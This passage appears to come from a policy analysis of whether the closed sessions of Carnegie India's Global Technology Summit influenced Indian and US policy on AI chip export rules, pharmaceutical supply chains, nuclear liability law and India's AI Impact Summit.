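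Quad leaders make their technology agreements at their own meetings. In Hiroshima in May 2023, they agreed on principles for technology standards, which Jaishankar cited in his semiconductor speech that July. On 17 November 2026, Modi joined a Quad meeting in Manila during a summit of Southeast Asian countries. At that meeting, the Quad expanded its cooperation on critical supply chains, cybersecurity, emerging technologies and maritime security, according to Hindustan Times' *Quad in Manila* (2026).

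The Global Technology Summit opened 15 days later. Afterwards, the Hindustan Times editorial *Navigating an era of tech disruption* (2026) listed the Quad and Pax Silica among the partnerships in which technology is increasingly important to Indian diplomacy. That is a fair description of Indian policy, but it does not show that the summit influenced the Quad.

### What the summit adds to official channels

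Jaishankar's 2021 remarks on the Quad and decoupling and his 2020 defence of self-reliance were answers to questions at the summit. They are more useful for understanding India's thinking than most of his prepared speeches there. A moderator at the summit can ask the minister what he means, whereas neither side has to explain a negotiated joint statement. The moderators are usually sympathetic, however, and Chaudhuri did not press him in 2020 when he skipped the question about data.

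The summit also gives visiting officials an audience of executives and researchers whom they would not meet in a government office. The best example is Finer's 2023 trip, when he could review iCET privately with Misri and also promote it publicly. The review was official business between the two governments and did not depend on the conference.

Another American visit was due just after the 2026 summit, which closed on 4 December. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state responsible for economic growth, energy and the environment, was to be in India from 5 to 7 December to promote Pax Silica. A US official told the news agency ANI that Helberg would take part in a different conference, the SANGAM Summit of the South Asia Network. The dates alone do not connect his trip with the Global Technology Summit.

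## What have the closed sessions produced?

The closed sessions of April 2025 led to at least two policy papers and dozens of recommendations. Governments later did some of what participants had asked for, but no public evidence shows that they did so because of the summit. Almost everything known about the sessions comes from Carnegie India, which organised them.

The table draws on the agenda and summaries in Carnegie India's 2025 report.

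| Session | Date | Who took part | A main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure (Track 1.5) | 10 April | Indian and US officials, companies, lawyers, civil society, experts | Simplify the US AI diffusion rule |
| India's AI summit | 10 April | Not stated | Practical results in farming, health and education |
| Digital public infrastructure | 10 April | Policymakers, technologists and business leaders from several countries | Common standards and independent accreditation |
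| Drug ingredients (Track 1.5) | 10 April | Government, industry, philanthropies, policy specialists | Build on India's existing factories |
| Civil nuclear cooperation | 10 April | Not stated | Change India's liability law |
| Cybersecurity | 11 April | Cyber ambassadors, other officials, industry, think tanks | Create an Indian cyber command |
| Geopolitics | 11 April | Not stated | Strengthen India's ties with Europe |
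| Farm technology | 12 April | Leaders of farm technology companies | Accurate AI tools in local languages |

Carnegie India does not record what the officials at these sessions said, or whether they promised to do anything afterwards. It also reports very little disagreement, although small groups at the workshop on digital public infrastructure debated open-source versus proprietary software and how to pay for the systems.

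The summaries suggest that people were not always much franker in closed sessions than in public ones. In the closed session on geopolitics, participants questioned how committed the United States was to the Indo-Pacific. Speakers on a public panel the same day also discussed declining American influence and contradictions in American strategy.

### AI infrastructure and the US chip rule

The AI infrastructure session took place five weeks before companies had to start complying with the US AI diffusion rule. Carnegie India published the fullest account, *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025), twelve days after the session.

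The Biden administration had put India in the rule's second tier, which limited how much American computing power it could buy. An executive from an American chip company warned that India would soon reach its cap of 50,000 graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI systems. The cap would be about 17,000 for the newest chips, because it was based on computing power and newer chips have more. The rule also stopped American cloud companies from placing more than 7 per cent of their AI computing capacity in any one second-tier country, which could have affected firms with large Indian operations.

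Chaudhuri and Mohanty thought the rule's goals of stopping chip smuggling and keeping companies from moving AI training to hostile countries were sound. However, they reported general agreement that Washington should revise the rule. They recommended basing each country's cap on its population, its use of AI and its "friendliness" to the United States. They also wanted less paperwork, since most affected companies already had safeguards against smuggling.

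The session also covered electricity for data centres, which need a large, steady supply. The recommendations included special zones with stable transmission, geothermal energy, American natural gas, and incentives for the state-owned manufacturer Bharat Heavy Electricals to make scarce transformers. Some participants suggested small modular reactors, which are compact nuclear plants. Chaudhuri and Mohanty considered these too expensive and slow for the near term, since each would take six to seven years. But participants in the nuclear session the same day called small reactors critical to India's AI goals, and Carnegie India did not reconcile the two conclusions.

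Participants wanted the two governments to endorse American open-weight models in a joint statement. Companies objected to draft Indian rules that would keep some personal data inside the country. The paper also proposes certifying AI systems as fit for particular uses, so that developers would not have to disclose their training data. Another proposal was for a single office to approve new data centres.

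Most of these changes would have helped American technology companies. The paper does not record any objection from the civil society representatives who attended. The paper and the 2025 summit report are not fully independent sources, because the report's summary of the session repeats the paper's conclusion almost word for word. Both give the authors' interpretation of the meeting, and readers have no minutes to compare it with.

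The US Commerce Department withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

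The complaint about second-tier status resembles India's, but the announcement does not mention India or the summit. Participants in the session had recommended better caps, but the department dropped the whole rule and promised a replacement. On the same day, it warned companies about using certain Huawei chips and about letting American chips be used to train Chinese AI models.

American industry began pressing for a change before the summit. CDO Magazine's *Commerce Department Pulls Plug on AI Chip Export Restrictions* (2025) mentions an industry backlash. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the Semiconductor Industry Association both attacked the rule in January 2025. The association's president, John Neuffer, later spoke on the summit's public panel about TRUST. The Trump administration also wanted to undo Biden's AI policies, so it had reasons to withdraw the rule even without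 advice from New Delhi.

American companies have since expanded their data centres in India. Google has started building a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft is investing $17.5 billion in India over four years, according to *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*, by Dhruva Jaishankar (the foreign minister's son) and Bean. The session's participants wanted this expansion, but India is also a huge market where both companies already had large businesses.

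### Drug ingredients

India and the United States both rely on China for active pharmaceutical ingredients and the chemicals needed to make them. Shruti Sharma, who was the summit's chief coordinator, describes this session in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (2025), a companion paper to the one on AI.

The main recommendation was to use Indian factories that already meet American regulatory standards, instead of building similar ones in the United States at greater cost. If some production had to move, the two governments would choose two or three products and start making them at existing American plants. They could then see what support a larger programme would need.

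Manufacturers also need to know that somebody will buy what they make, so the paper recommends that governments or trusted third parties estimate American demand and that buyers commit to purchases in advance. Other options were government stockpiles and a drug version of the two countries' defence supply arrangement, under which each can ask the other to give its orders priority. To help manufacturers compete with very low Chinese prices, the governments could set minimum prices, share the cost of subsidies or restrict imports. Sharma does not estimate what these measures would cost patients or taxpayers.

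India would do some of the work alone. It would run its three stages of drug approval at the same time instead of one after another, and seek permanent membership of the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common technical standards for medicines.

In August 2025, President Trump ordered officials to stockpile ingredients for critical medicines, preferably made in America. The stockpile matches one of the session's suggestions, but the preference for American production goes against its main recommendation.

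Carnegie India included both Track 1.5 papers in *100 Days of TRUST and Trump*, a collection by Chaudhuri, Mohanty and colleagues that also has chapters on space and semiconductors.

### The three-way forum and the nuclear session

Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri opened the India–US–Europe forum that Carnegie India and the German Marshall Fund held on 9 April with cautious remarks that an Indian official could have made in public. He said India and the United States were working more closely on AI, space, defence and chips, despite the uncertainty over tariffs. He also said that troops had finished disengaging at the disputed border with China and that trade kept growing, but that relations were not yet back to normal. He expected more cooperation with Europe on AI and 6G, the next generation of mobile networks.

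The later discussions, which Carnegie India reports without naming the speakers, were blunter. Participants saw India's opaque regulation, state monopolies and ties with Russia as obstacles to working with the United States. They also complained about slow reform of American export controls. Their proposals included an ambitious joint space mission and a new technology agreement as significant as the two countries' 2008 civil nuclear deal. In the session on digital public infrastructure, participants said the European Union was wary of India's model because of concerns about data protection and American control of cloud services.

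The forum's participants also described amendments to India's nuclear liability law as a breakthrough. Parliament had not passed any amendments, so they must have meant the ones the government had promised. The finance minister had announced the plan in the budget speech on 1 February 2025, and Modi and Trump welcomed it in their joint statement twelve days later. The nuclear session took place on 10 April, after the government had committed to changing the law.

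Participants mainly objected to Section 17(b) of the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010, which let a plant's operator recover compensation from a supplier whose faulty equipment caused an accident. The usual international practice is to hold only the operator liable, unless a contract provides otherwise or the supplier intended the damage. Participants wanted India to follow that practice and gradually open the industry to companies outside the government's Department of Atomic Energy. They also asked for longer loan repayment periods, but saw no need to renegotiate the 2008 deal.

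India's government introduced the SHANTI Bill on 15 December 2025, both houses passed it by 18 December, and the president gave assent on 20 December, according to World Nuclear News' *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process* (2025). Toppo's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill* (2025) explains that it replaced the 2010 liability act and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962. Private companies can now build, own and operate nuclear plants under a government licence, according to News On AIR's *President Droupadi Murmu grants assent to SHANTI Bill passed by Parliament* (2025).

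The new law removed the clause on suppliers' liability. Opposition members walked out of the lower house because they wanted a parliamentary committee to examine the bill first, according to World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* (2025).

The law closely matches what participants in the nuclear session had requested, but there is no sign that the session contributed to it. Lokendra Sharma's *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* (2026) describes the law as a response to long-standing demands for reform. At most, the session may have helped officials with the details of a change they had already announced.

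### Preparing India's AI summit

Participants in another session on 10 April advised on India's AI Impact Summit. They wanted small businesses, smaller cities and poorer countries to have a real part in it. They also suggested discussing how to pay for AI projects and how export controls affect access to the technology.

Some of the advice concerned AI safety. Participants wanted India to continue the commitments made at earlier summits in Britain, South Korea and France. At the South Korean summit in 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their most powerful models. Carnegie India's recommendations on the AI summit also include more voluntary commitments by companies and an AI safety institute "rooted in democratic values". The institute was another request for something already planned, as the Indian government had announced one in January 2025.

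On 12 April, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, gave a public speech about the AI summit. He said the series of summits had begun with concerns about safety and moved towards delivering practical benefits. He wanted India's summit to showcase innovation and deal with shortages of computing power and skilled people. He also acknowledged the need for responsible regulation. MeitY hosted the AI summit, so his speech is a better guide to the government's intentions than the recommendations.

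The AI Impact Summit in February 2026 largely followed this approach. *What Is at Stake as Global Leaders Gather for India's AI Summit* (Bansal, 2026) reported that organisers and policy specialists expected it to focus on uses of AI in areas such as health care, farming and education. Safety remained on the programme as "Safe & Trusted AI", one of seven themes listed in *Carnegie India to host Global Technology Summit an innovation dialogue in Delhi* (Lokmat Times, 2025). A safety theme provides less continuity than holding companies to their earlier promises, which would have been closer to the session's aims.

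Of the three cases, only this one has a documented link to the Global Technology Summit series. The December 2025 Innovation Dialogue was an official preliminary event, which gave Carnegie India a recognised role in the preparations for the AI summit. The role was small, as there were close to 500 such events in six months by Bansal's count. The Dialogue also came late, after MeitY had announced the AI summit's flagship initiatives in September.

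Five days after the Dialogue, Carnegie India helped hold a private roundtable in California with the Observer Research Foundation and its American affiliate, ORF America. The roundtable was meant to shape India's approach to the AI summit, according to ORF America's *The Need for New Deals* (2025). Participants advised India to choose a clear focus instead of trying to cover every AI issue, but the summit's programme had nearly a hundred main events, on subjects from mental health to jobs. The summit's emphasis on practical benefits probably owed more to the government's own priorities and to the previous summit in Paris, which had already shifted attention from safety to "action".

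### Why the order of events proves little

In each of these cases, participants made a recommendation and a government later did something similar. The governments could easily have done so without the sessions. Organisers choose topics that governments are already working on, and participants may know which decisions are coming. A company can also make the same request at a conference and in a private meeting with a minister, and only the private meeting may have influenced the decision.

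Carnegie India also published so many recommendations that some were likely to be adopted anyway. Others were not, such as the 2025 panel's call to fund India's AI mission properly. Bansal reported that the government had cut the mission's budget by half.

Better evidence would be an unusual idea that first appeared in a session and later in an official document. For example, if the Commerce Department had adopted chip caps based on population and use of AI, the AI infrastructure session would have been a plausible source. Internal memos or interviews with officials could also help. Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) to argue that unofficial contacts between American and Soviet scientists influenced Soviet arms control policy. Nobody has published comparable evidence about the Global Technology Summit.

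### Are such dialogues worth holding?

Closed sessions can be useful even if they don't directly change a policy. Dalia Dassa Kaye studied unofficial dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia in *Talking to the Enemy* (2007) and found that they rarely led to quick breakthroughs. More often, they changed how participants understood the other side, after which some of the participants' ideas might gradually reach officials. But those talks were between adversaries. India and the United States are partners with many official channels, so an unofficial meeting adds less.

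The sessions can still give officials early warning of a problem. The chip executive's estimate that India's limit would be about 17,000 of the newest chips was specific enough for an official to check and use. Carnegie India's papers also gave both governments proposals within two weeks, which could save officials some drafting. The contacts people make may help too, although they can be lost when people change jobs. Carnegie's website now describes Chaudhuri, Mohanty and Shruti Sharma as former staff.

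These benefits are hard to check without a public record, and the organisers have an interest in presenting their work as successful. A similar problem affects the *U.S.–India AI and Emerging Technology Compact*, a report that the Special Competitive Studies Project wrote with ORF America after two other Track 1.5 dialogues. ORF America's *U.S.-India AI Cooperation Hinges on Standards and Infrastructure* says that Indian and American working groups now use the Compact as a reference. This may be true, but ORF America is assessing its own work.

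Closed meetings can also leave out people who would disagree. The farm technology workshop discussed what farmers need, but the only participants Carnegie India mentions are industry leaders. The summary of the nuclear session records no one defending suppliers' liability, although removing it became a major dispute when the bill reached parliament. Officials who relied only on that session would have underestimated the opposition.

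The ministry's announcement of the 2026 summit did not list the subjects of the closed sessions. No account of those discussions had appeared by 5 December, the day after the summit ended.
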